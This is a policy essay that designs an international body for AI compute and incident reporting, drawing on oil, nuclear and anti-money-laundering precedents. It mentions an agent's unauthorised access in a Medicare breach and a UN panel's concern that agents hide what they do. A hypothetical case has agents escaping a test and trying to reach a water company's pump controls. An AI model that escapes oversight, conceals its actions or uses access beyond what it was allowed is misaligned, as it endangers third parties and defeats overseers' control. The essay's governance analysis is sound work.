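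Immunity protects the body's files and staff from courts and police. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems and the company sued the developer, the company's lawyers might ask a judge to order the reporting body to hand over everything the developer had told it in confidence. The UN and the OECD can generally refuse such orders in their member countries, and nobody can sue their staff over official work. A new body would need the same immunity, above all in the country where it keeps its files. A court could still demand the developer's own copies.

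The budget clause should specify who pays, in what shares and for how long. The amendment clause matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the reporting form will probably need to change every year.

### The oil agency: a decision and a treaty

When Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973, the OECD already had a scheme for sharing oil within Europe. Its members never used it, because activating it required all of them to agree. The International Energy Agency's history of its founding quotes Ulf Lantzke, the agency's first director, who gave several reasons for this failure but thought "lack of information" was decisive. The OECD had sent its members a questionnaire during the crisis, with little success.

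The OECD's founding convention also requires unanimity to create a new agency, but a member that abstains does not block a decision and is not bound by it. Finland, France and Greece abstained when the council adopted the OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency* (1974) on 15 November. The decision set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) within the OECD. The IEA's staff belong to the OECD's secretariat but answer to the IEA's own governing board, and its budget is a separate part of the OECD's.

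Sixteen governments signed the treaty three days later. They agreed to apply it provisionally from that day, as far as their existing laws allowed, so the agency was at work 13 months after the embargo began. The treaty did not fully enter into force until January 1976. Entry into force required at least six countries with 60% of the votes. The others could therefore have gone ahead without the United States, but not if Japan or Germany had stayed out too.

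The IEA's board can make decisions that bind its members. Members must supply the data described in the treaty and cannot withdraw for the first three years.

### Six months after Chernobyl

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a treaty on such accidents on 26 September. It needed the consent of only three states, which it received that day, so it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's notice of the convention (1986). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties today.

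The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) is a few pages long. If radioactive material from an accident might cross a border and affect safety in another country, the government responsible must immediately notify that country and the IAEA. It must then promptly tell them what it knows about the accident's cause and likely course, and keep them updated. Every party must have a contact point available at all hours. Governments may also report accidents the treaty does not cover.

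This speed was possible partly because the treaty created no new organisation. The IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point. Governments that want a similar treaty for AI could prepare by agreeing on a voluntary reporting form now.

A convention on AI incidents could copy most of the nuclear treaty's text, replacing the release of radioactive material with an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in another country. That definition would have covered the Medicare breach. But the nuclear treaty relies on governments knowing about accidents in their own reactors, and only OpenAI knew what its agent had done in Australia.

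Enforcement is also weak. Each government judges for itself whether an accident could matter abroad. Disputes still unresolved after a year can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out of both when it joins.

### A summit declaration

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, through a declaration at their Paris summit in July 1989. Its original members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. It published 40 recommendations in April 1990. It still has no treaty, and the OECD hosts its secretariat.

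The task force cannot legally compel anyone, but it can apply pressure effectively. Its members assess one another's laws and publish the results. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they fix them, and the worst cases go on a "black list", which can lead members to take countermeasures. Banks tend to ask more questions about payments from listed countries, so a government that never joined the task force may still change its laws to get off a list.

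The researcher Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed using this model for AI safety rules, but it suits a reporting body less well. Banks make it costly for a country to be on the lists, and no comparable institutions impose costs over incident reports. Assessors can also read a country's reporting law far more easily than they can check whether its reports are complete.

A non-binding agreement would probably suit the United States best. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, notes that American policy has shifted from treaties towards such agreements. The US-China incident channel is one example. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but CBS News mentioned no equivalent document for the AI channel.

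### A General Assembly resolution

UN members decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted 11 months later without a vote, set out the panel's rules. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They summarise existing research and may not cover military AI.

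The United States demanded a recorded vote when the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

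The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It then worked faster, announcing an assessment of the Hugging Face breach two months after OpenAI admitted its role, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

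OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had all published accounts of that breach. If they had kept quiet, the panel could not have demanded documents, because a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige governments or companies to supply data.

| Founding | Time to operation | What it can compel | Who pays | How its rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, decision and treaty | 13 months from the embargo | Governments must supply data and follow board decisions | Members, in fixed shares | Unanimity, with a majority vote on details of the data |
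| Nuclear accident convention | 6 months from Chernobyl | Governments must notify | Mainly the IAEA | Two-thirds of all parties, binding only those that consent |
| Financial Action Task Force, declaration | 9 months from the summit to its first standards | Nothing by law; lists create pressure | Members | Agreement among members |
| UN scientific panel, resolution | 17 months from the decision to its first meeting | Nothing | Existing UN funds and donations | A new resolution |

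The IEA's rule for changing its data requirements is the best one for an AI body to copy. The IEA's treaty lists broad subjects, such as stocks and prices. Adding a subject needs unanimity, but a majority can decide exactly which figures to collect on each. An AI treaty could name training compute as a subject and let a majority decide how to count reinforcement learning. Under the nuclear convention's rule, countries that rejected a change would keep using the old form, and their figures would no longer be comparable with everyone else's.

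### Why national law matters

A government can report only the information its own law lets it collect and share. The IEA treaty therefore requires each member to pass any legislation it needs to carry out its duties.

New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* (1976) is a short example of such a law. It lets a minister order oil companies to keep records and supply information that New Zealand must give the IEA. Officials can enter business premises at reasonable hours, after giving notice, to check what a company has told them. Refusing to report and knowingly making a false statement are offences. Directors who consent to an offence are personally liable.

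The United States has a separate law on sending the data abroad, *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency* (US Code, 2021). The energy secretary gives the data to the secretary of state, who can send them to the IEA. Officials must normally combine trade secrets with other companies' data first. If another law protects the data's confidentiality, the department in charge of collecting them must specifically agree to the transfer.

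The United States has neither kind of law for AI. California will hold incident reports, but it cannot share them as a member of a treaty body because only the federal government can join one. If the United States joined a reporting body now, it would have little to send except what companies had volunteered.

A member's law would need at least these clauses, in plain words:

1. A company that trains a model above the agreed compute threshold, or supplies chips for the training, must complete the international form and send it to the national reporting office.
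2. A developer must report serious AI incidents to the office by the international deadline. It must tell victims as soon as it knows of the harm, whatever country they are in.
3. The office may order a company to keep records, answer questions and correct its reports. Officials may visit business premises after giving notice.
4. The office may send reports to the international body, despite other laws on trade secrets, in as much detail as the founding agreement requires.
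5. Nobody may publish the confidential parts of a report, or use a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it.
6. A company that fails to report, or knowingly files a false report, must pay a fine of up to a stated share of its worldwide turnover.
7. The office may update the form and the threshold when the international body changes them, without a new act of parliament.
8. The government may withhold information only under the national security exception.

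The fourth clause is easy to overlook because most reporting laws are written for information that stays in the country. The European Commission already has this problem with the compute figures it collects. The fine also needs to be large enough to deter frontier developers. New Zealand's maximum for withholding oil data was NZ$2,000, which would be too small.

Companies may fear that foreign governments will use the body to get information that those governments' own laws don't let them demand. The IEA treaty has a rule against this, at least for its general data on companies. Under that rule, a government is not entitled to information about a company in its territory that it could not legally demand from a purely domestic one.

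### How wide a security exception can be

Governments will insist on keeping some information secret, and the American oil law has a broad exemption they could copy. Under the US Code, the president can stop any transfer of data to the IEA that would be inconsistent with national security interests, harm competition or break antitrust law.

Such a wide exception does limited damage to oil statistics, because the IEA can estimate one country's missing figures from its neighbours' trade. It would damage a compute register much more. Suppose members carry out ten frontier training runs in a year, one of 10^27 FLOP and nine of 10^26. A government that withholds only the largest run removes a tenth of the entries but 53% of the compute. If the body sets next year's reporting threshold at a tenth of the largest reported run, withholding that run also lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP,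 so many ordinary models would have to be reported.

The wording of the exception would determine what a government could hide:

| What a government may withhold | Largest commercial training run | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything it considers contrary to its security interests | Can withhold | Can withhold | Can withhold |
| Anything about a model that its armed forces use | Can withhold if the military is a customer | Can withhold if the military uses a model involved | Can withhold if the military uses the model |
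| Models and data centres that only its military or intelligence agencies use | Must report | Must report | Must report |

The middle wording could cover most frontier AI, even though it sounds moderate, because leading developers sell to defence ministries. The narrowest wording has precedents. The IEA leaves military stocks out of its count of emergency reserves, and the UN panel may study only civilian AI. The nuclear convention is stricter. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems to include those on warships, but its list of facilities does not mention weapons.

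Even the narrowest wording would let a government hide a commercial project by moving it into a secret programme. The body could limit this by requiring members to state each year how many reports they withheld. A government could also leave out individual details, such as a data centre's address, and still file the rest of the report. But it should never be able to stop a developer from warning a foreign victim, though the developer need not say what the model was for.

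American officials would probably ask for the wide exception they already have for oil, and China would want something similar. The body could let a country withhold more if it marks each missing report as withheld and gives up access to other members' figures of the same kind. The exception is too wide if a government can hide the largest commercial training run, or an incident with a foreign victim, without other members knowing that anything is missing.

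### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a plan by Canada and France to create an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. It began in 2020 with 15 members. *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024) describes what went wrong over the next four years.

The structure of the Global Partnership on AI gave too much control to its founders. The OECD hosted the secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris organised the expert work, and other members felt they had little say. Relying on these centres also made the partnership harder to fund, because governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. As a result, the budget was unstable and staff kept leaving.

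Members also disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Many of its experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted practical tools for carrying out existing government policies. Meanwhile, the OECD produced a definition of AI and began tracking incidents. In 2024 the partnership, which had 29 members, merged with the OECD's AI work.

A reporting body could avoid confusion about its purpose by starting with one form and a list of who must complete it, but securing funding would be harder.

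### Paying for it

Brookings estimates that a new international AI body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. At $6 million a year, and assuming $200,000 per employee including office costs, the body could employ 30 people. Staffing one emergency desk around the clock would take about five of them. This budget is enough for a small data office but not for testing models. Britain spends about 15 times as much on its national AI institute.

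Sharing the cost in proportion to compute seems fair but would be risky. If the United States paid 70% and then left, the body would have $1.8 million a year, enough for nine people. The UN caps any country's share of its regular budget at 22%. If the body adopted the same cap, it could still pay for 23 people after an American withdrawal. Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reported that Washington had already withdrawn from several UN agencies and sharply cut its funding.

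Any frontier developer could easily cover the reporting body's whole budget, but it would then be funding the office that checks its reports. The UN panel can accept company donations as long as they are public. A reporting body should be stricter. Members' dues should pay for the core staff, and the body should accept company money only for purposes such as training officials from poor countries.

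### Choosing a host

The OECD is the quickest legal route to setting up the body. It has the common incident framework, and a new agency could use its immunities and payroll, as the International Energy Agency does. Members that dislike the plan could abstain without blocking it, but the United States is a member, so it would have to at least abstain.

China does not belong to the Global Partnership on AI and has reason to be wary of it. According to Brookings, the United States joined in 2020 partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. But the partnership's merger with the OECD's AI work brought in six countries from outside the OECD, so a new agency would not have to copy the International Energy Agency's rule that only OECD members can join.

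**The UN** could include everyone but would face determined American opposition. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council the next day against letting dialogue drift into global governance.

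**The network of national AI institutes** has the most relevant technical staff. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, launched it in 2024. The network has no treaty, and many of its institutes cannot demand documents from companies. It could help design the reporting forms and test whether people in different countries fill them in consistently, but it would be a poor place to keep confidential files.

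**A new organisation** could choose its members freely and be based in a country that both the United States and China accept. But it would first have to negotiate immunities with that country and build an administration from nothing. Brookings advises the UN to use an existing body instead, and *International AI Institutions* finds that governments increasingly prefer using existing bodies.

It would probably be most practical to separate compute reporting from incident reporting. An autonomous agency at the OECD could collect compute figures under a treaty that members apply provisionally. A short convention on incidents, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents, could be open to every country, with a UN agency keeping the list of contact points. China could then join the incident system without dealing with the OECD. Neither system would produce much American data until Congress passed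 a reporting law.

### What the UN can decide in 2026 and 2027

The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is meant to build political support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027. An informal meeting cannot adopt a resolution, so the plenary will not create an institution or start treaty talks.

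The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, scientists and others. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating format with no new money from the UN's regular budget. The 2027 meeting in New York has a slightly stronger role than the first. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These could include incident reporting but would not be binding.

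The common understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's digital agreement, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments may then decide whether, and on what terms, to continue the panel and the Dialogue. They could use the review to give the panel a role in incident reporting.

The Assembly can start negotiating a treaty before that review. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, beginning with scientific cooperation on testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration calling for a resolution to open negotiations. The UN's framework convention on climate change entered into force a little over three years after such a resolution. At that pace, an AI convention would not take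 effect until 2030.

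## Growth from data collection to policy

A reporting body could go on collecting data indefinitely, as the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) has done since 2001, or it could gradually move into policy. That growth could have four stages:

1. Publication: the body collects reports, then publishes figures and accounts of incidents.
2. Early warning: it also analyses confidential reports and warns governments and developers of danger.
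3. Policy review: it examines members' laws and recommends changes.
4. Coordinated action: governments carry out measures they agreed in advance whenever an incident meets a set trigger.

| Stage | New power | Staff and data | Who must consent | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Collect a short form and publish the parts that are not confidential | About 10 people; developer's name, compute total and counting method; mandatory incident reports | Governments that supply data | Eight of the ten or so frontier developers, including some in both the United States and China, file on time for four quarters |
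| Early warning | Hold confidential files, question developers and send warnings within days | About 30 people; the full forms, compute providers' records and voluntary reports | The same governments, under laws that allow confidential transfers; developers, for voluntary reports | No serious leak for a year, and outside reviewers find that recipients acted on most warnings |
| Policy review | Assess members' rules and publish recommendations | About 50 people, plus assessors on loan from members; laws, enforcement records and lessons from incidents | Each member under review | Most members act on the advice, and two separate teams rate nine in ten past incidents within one level of each other |
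| Coordinated action | Make the finding that starts the agreed measures | A few more analysts; developers' logs and victims' records within hours | Governments that host frontier developers, and their legislatures where the measures need new law | None |

The staff numbers are rough. About $6 million a year would pay for the 30 early-warning staff, and using reviewers on loan would keep later costs down.

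Compute reporting and incident reporting can develop at different speeds. Chinese and American developers may take years to file compute figures, but a body can send useful warnings about incidents once it has a few reports and working contact points. The test with two rating teams matters most for coordinated action, because if trained analysts can't agree on how serious an incident was, governments would spend the first days of an emergency arguing about whether it qualified as an emergency.

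### The case for starting with data

The argument for this order has three premises:

1. Governments will agree to share data sooner than they will agree to common rules.
2. Data work builds trust among members and skill among the staff.
3. Members that trust the body will later give it stronger powers.

It also assumes that the stronger powers will arrive before anyone needs them.

Some sources support the claim that data is easier to agree on. Chatham House considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both leading powers at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. A short reporting form requires neither treaty limits on industry nor access to this confidential information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and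 colleagues put transparency first among measures they think worth taking even if automated AI research turns out to be fairly safe. But they would legally require companies to disclose only information about managing risk, not their general scientific findings.

The premise is much weaker for compute, since none of the year's international calls included a request for compute figures. The United States and China did agree in principle to tell each other about incidents.

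Acid rain is probably the best example of data leading to stronger powers. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution that set no limits on emissions, but they agreed to support a monitoring network that measured how much of each country's sulphur fell on its neighbours. Six years later, many of them signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, although Britain and the United States stayed out. The measurements helped because they showed governments damage to their own lakes and forests, whereas a compute register would mostly show them what their rivals were doing.

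### How the oil agency's work grew

The International Energy Agency (IEA) had some form of all four powers almost from the start, rather than earning them by first proving itself as a statistics office. Its 1974 treaty, agreed soon after the oil embargo, created both the information system and the emergency oil-sharing rules. The treaty also included a long-term programme to save energy and develop alternatives to imported oil, such as coal and nuclear power. The agency has reviewed members' energy policies since the 1970s.

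The agency has since taken on more subjects. As members looked for ways to meet their climate goals, it did more work on clean energy, and in 2021 it published a path to net-zero emissions that required no new oil and gas fields. It now also studies AI. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reported that the agency had used satellite images to follow the construction of 93 large AI data centres.

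The agency's wider policy work has put its membership at risk. In September 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said his country would either reform the IEA or leave it, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding. Wright wants the agency to concentrate on its "core mission", but people disagree about what that includes. Laura Cozzi, the IEA's director of sustainability, said that policies for energy security and for the move away from fossil fuels had become strongly aligned, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran war energy shock to permanently reshape global energy sector, says IEA*.

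Wright had already warned in February that the United States might leave the agency, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. The agency coordinated its largest release of emergency oil in March, but the quarrel over climate scenarios continued and he repeated the threat in September. An American withdrawal would damage both the emergency work and the scenarios. An AI body could reduce this risk by putting policy review and coordinated action in separate agreements. A government that disliked the body's recommendations could then leave the policy review agreement and keep sending incident reports.

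### How nuclear inspections grew

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also had strong powers on paper from the beginning. Its 1957 statute gave inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people, but only for nuclear projects that governments had placed under its safeguards. These safeguards are checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons, and few projects were under them at first. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues that the agency is a good precedent for AI because it worked inside nuclear facilities instead of only studying their effects.

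The agency's reach expanded after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly.

Governments responded in 1997 with a model for an additional agreement, usually called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must tell the agency more about their nuclear industry, and must let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

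The Additional Protocol came 40 years after the statute, and the agency got its new powers because the old ones had failed. Its routine work still helped by training inspectors who could use the new powers.

Even good inspections do not guarantee action. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Wasil points out that the IAEA cannot punish countries and has to refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has the same problem. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia backed Syria and blocked stronger measures in the Council. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports a similar agency for AI but notes that the IAEA's work did not prevent the attacks on Iran, even though almost nobody doubted its main findings about the country.

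Governments gave both agencies their main powers after a shock, not as trust slowly grew. The agencies' data work mattered because it had produced people and methods that were ready to use. An AI body should therefore draft agreements for policy review and coordinated action before a serious incident occurs, so that governments have a text to sign if one changes their minds.

### Objections to growing in stages

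Members may stop at publishing data. They would have the data they wanted without any constraints, and they could tell critics that an international body was already dealing with the problem. Accascina worries that arrangements between AI laboratories and their host governments are becoming permanent, and that every later decision will tend to extend them.

The founding agreement could make stopping harder by reversing the default, as the IEA does with its emergency measures. Once the body had passed the publication test, it would move to early warning unless a two-thirds majority objected. This would not work for policy review or coordinated action, because no government would accept such powers by default. If members stopped at early warning, incident reporting would still be useful, but the compute register would be less so, because its main purpose is to notify governments that are prepared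 to act.

A second worry is that companies will hide more once their reports have consequences. In purely financial terms, a company gains by reporting only if:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in staff time and bad publicity, the penalty for hiding it is $50 million, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Hiding the incident has an expected cost of $5 million, so reporting is cheaper. If the report could lead governments to suspend a model for a month, at a cost of $300 million, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion for reporting to remain cheaper.

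The body should therefore improve its checks before attaching consequences to reports. A 60% chance of discovery would reduce the necessary penalty to $500 million. Governments could also impose harsher consequences on companies that did not report, for example by suspending a model for longer if a victim revealed the incident instead of the company.

Political pressure on analysts is harder to detect than a missing report. Wright accused the IEA of producing scenarios that were politically popular. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, the agency's annual outlook has since 2025 again included a scenario based only on policies already in force, which assumes that governments abandon their other plans. The 2026 outlook also kept the net-zero scenario, which Wright had said in February the United States did not need, as the Bulgarian newspaper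 24 Chasa reported. This makes the return of the other scenario look less like a concession to Washington.

Scenarios are easier to distort than measurements because they depend on assumptions about the future. An AI body could partly avoid this problem by not publishing forecasts. It would still have to make judgements, such as how to rate an incident, so it should publish its rating rules and any disagreement among its analysts.

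The most serious objection is that AI may develop faster than the institution. If the body needed at least a year to pass each test, it would take at least three years to reach coordinated action. Fist and colleagues report that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At those rates, they would double about five times in software and seven in cybersecurity before the body could start an emergency response. Brundage adds that some dangerous changes in AI could conceivably take hours or minutes, though nobody knows.

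The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) supports a gradual path from voluntary pledges to an international enforcement body, but says AI development must slow down first. Anthropic took a small step of this kind on 30 November, when it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run to improve safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Governments are less willing to slow down. President Trump opposes it and has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

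The founding agreement could instead let governments skip stages in an emergency. From the body's first day, any member should be able to call a meeting within 48 hours, even if the body cannot make recommendations. This would save governments from having to decide who should attend, but it would not make up for a missing response plan.

### Separating incident work from policy

A company will be less candid with analysts who are also writing rules for it. In American aviation, NASA collects voluntary reports, a separate regulator writes the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board leads crash investigations. According to analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, independent investigations and protected reporting helped build American leadership in aviation.

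The US National Transportation Safety Board began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because it sometimes had to criticise the department. It makes recommendations, which the transport secretary must answer within 90 days, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules.

An AI body could put a similar firewall between its incident unit and its policy staff. The incident unit would have its own director, budget and files. Policy staff would see the published accounts and lessons, with names removed, but could not open a confidential report or ask who had filed it. Policy staff would have to reply publicly to the unit's recommendations within 90 days.

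The firewall might lead policy staff to recommend a poor rule because they lacked a detail that colleagues in the same office had on file. Duplicate managers and computer systems would take up several posts in an office of 30. Even without names, policy staff could often guess which company a report was about.

Coordinated action is harder because somebody has to use incident reports to decide whether the trigger has been reached. The best rule is probably to let mandatory reports and victims' evidence, but not voluntary near-miss reports, start emergency measures. If a voluntary report revealed a continuing danger, the incident unit could warn those at risk and ask the national authority to investigate independently. The unit's director would determine how severe the incident was, and governments would decide how to respond.

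### Trager's plan: standards first

Trager (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December, proposes nearly the reverse order. Robert Trager, who helps lead an Oxford University programme on AI governance, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now. He thinks governments could instead set up an international standards body within months. The plan works as follows:

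1. Governments create the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, as the G7 did with the Financial Action Task Force.
2. Members adopt common safety standards. These could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside monitoring and safety tests. They could also allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision, with a way to stop it.
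3. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
4. The body certifies countries that meet the standards and lists those that do not.
5. Members trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. They could refuse AI services that depend on a poorly regulated country, and refuse to sell it chips, cloud computing or advanced models.
6. The body monitors compliance with data from compute providers and information that leading developers agree to share.

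The body would not send inspectors into companies. Trager argues that anyone can check whether a country has adopted a standard by reading its laws. For example, the body could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents just by reading American statutes and executive orders. It would also update its standards quickly after an incident, as the task force did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

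Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to join. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory. Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

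The plan builds on *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). One option in the report is to make enforcing the trade rules a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. The report also proposes rewards, including shared access to safe AI technology and help with monitoring for countries that lack the staff. Other writers support parts of the approach. Fortune (2026) published an argument in May that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to require safety tests and audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

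The main advantage of starting with standards is that the body could affect companies' behaviour without waiting years for good statistics. Starting with standards would also avoid the foreign access to model weights that China rejects. But governments would first have to agree on what is safe enough. The 2023 report's scheme requires sufficient consensus on minimum standards, and governments have not yet agreed even on the definition of an incident.

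Reading laws also shows only what companies are supposed to do. In August, it was still unclear whether companies were complying with California's reporting law. To check compliance, Trager's body would need the same compute records and incident reports as a data body, and it would have the same gap in coverage of developers that own their data centres.

Members would also be unlikely to list the United States. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave it the lowest rating on its standard for identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list. Countries that depend on American AI would have even more reason not to list it.

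The two orders can be combined. The first standard could require every member to make its developers report serious incidents. Governments could adopt it before they agreed on any rules about how to build AI, and the reports would provide the data needed to write those rules.

### Compute permits

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* goes further than Trager and would limit training itself. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them and issue permits that developers could trade. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating, and money from permit auctions could help poorer countries pay for auditors.

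If a permit for 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million, the example run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would normally need 24 permits, costing $24 million. The cost would fall to $19.2 million with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, or rise to $36 million with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5.

The scheme needs accurate compute figures from its first day. The European Commission's 30% margin of error is acceptable for a register, but under this scheme a developer that understated the example run's compute by 30% would save $7.2 million. Europe's carbon market, for example, opened in 2005 without reliable figures for each site's emissions. The first verified figures, in 2006, showed that companies had received more permits than they needed, and the permit price collapsed. Regulators later used the verified figures to set tighter caps, and Christoph says emissions covered by the market have fallen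 by about 47%.

A cap on compute would also go out of date much faster than a cap on carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage every year, but the Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimates that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If so, regulators would have to cut a cap of 10^27 FLOP to 10^26 after one year to keep the same limit on ability. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split training runs to avoid the rules. He would use permits alongside safety tests and incident reporting.

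| Approach | What governments must agree on first | Data needed at the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | A short reporting form | Little, and it can be incomplete | May never lead to action |
| Trager's standards body | Minimum safety rules and trade restrictions | Members' laws, then compute and incident data | Laws may not match practice |
| Compute permits | A worldwide or regional cap | Accurate figures for every large run | Strong incentive to understate compute |

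### An undeclared run and a near miss

A hypothetical case shows what the body could do at each stage. A company in country A has 50,000 chips in its own data centre. It uses 10,000 of them for 70 days to train a model, a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and tells nobody. Three months later, agents running on the model escape from a test. They obtain passwords for a water company in country B and try to log in to the system that controls its pumps, but an engineer there blocks them. The developer has noticed the escape by then, but needs 30 hours to shut down every agent. The incident scores 0 for harm and 4 for control on the severity scale.

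At the publication stage, the body would know nothing about the training run. Country B could report the attempted break-in and the body would publish an account, probably without knowing whose agents were responsible. If the company behind the agents later admitted its role, anyone could see that its model was missing from the register. This would embarrass the company, but other water companies would have had no help in the meantime.

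With early warning powers, the body would have a small chance of noticing the run. The run used about 17 million chip-hours, roughly 16% of what the company's chips could supply in 90 days, and ordinary customer traffic could account for that much. The body could do much more after the break-in attempt. It would warn water companies in every country and ask each frontier developer to say within 24 hours whether its agents were involved. The company would have to admit what had happened or lie in writing. If it admitted it, the body would then ask why the model had no run number.

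At the policy review stage, assessors would examine why country A had not known about the model either. If its law covered only models that companies intended to sell, they would recommend extending it to internal models, publish the government's answer and check a year later whether it had changed the law. If the law already covered the model, they would examine whether anyone was enforcing it.

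The control rating of 4 would trigger coordinated action. The director of the incident unit would make a formal finding based on country B's evidence, and governments would meet within 48 hours. Under measures agreed in advance, country A would order the company to suspend the model and preserve its logs. Compute providers in other member countries would refuse new training jobs from the company until independent evaluators had examined the model. The Institute for Progress suggests that one possible trigger is an incident or series of incidents that causes a certain amount of harm. This case would not have met that condition, because the engineer prevented the harm.

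Country A might still refuse to act. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a conditional slowdown would fail because each government would have to restrain its companies without being sure that its rivals were doing the same. The other members could cut off the company's access to outside computing power, but the company has its own data centre and might not need any.

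Trager's body could list country A if the country's law had a gap, and the threat to its chip imports might persuade it to act. If the law was sound and the company had broken it, country A would probably keep its certificate. Under a permit scheme, the company would have had an extra reason to hide the run, because declaring it would have cost about $24 million.
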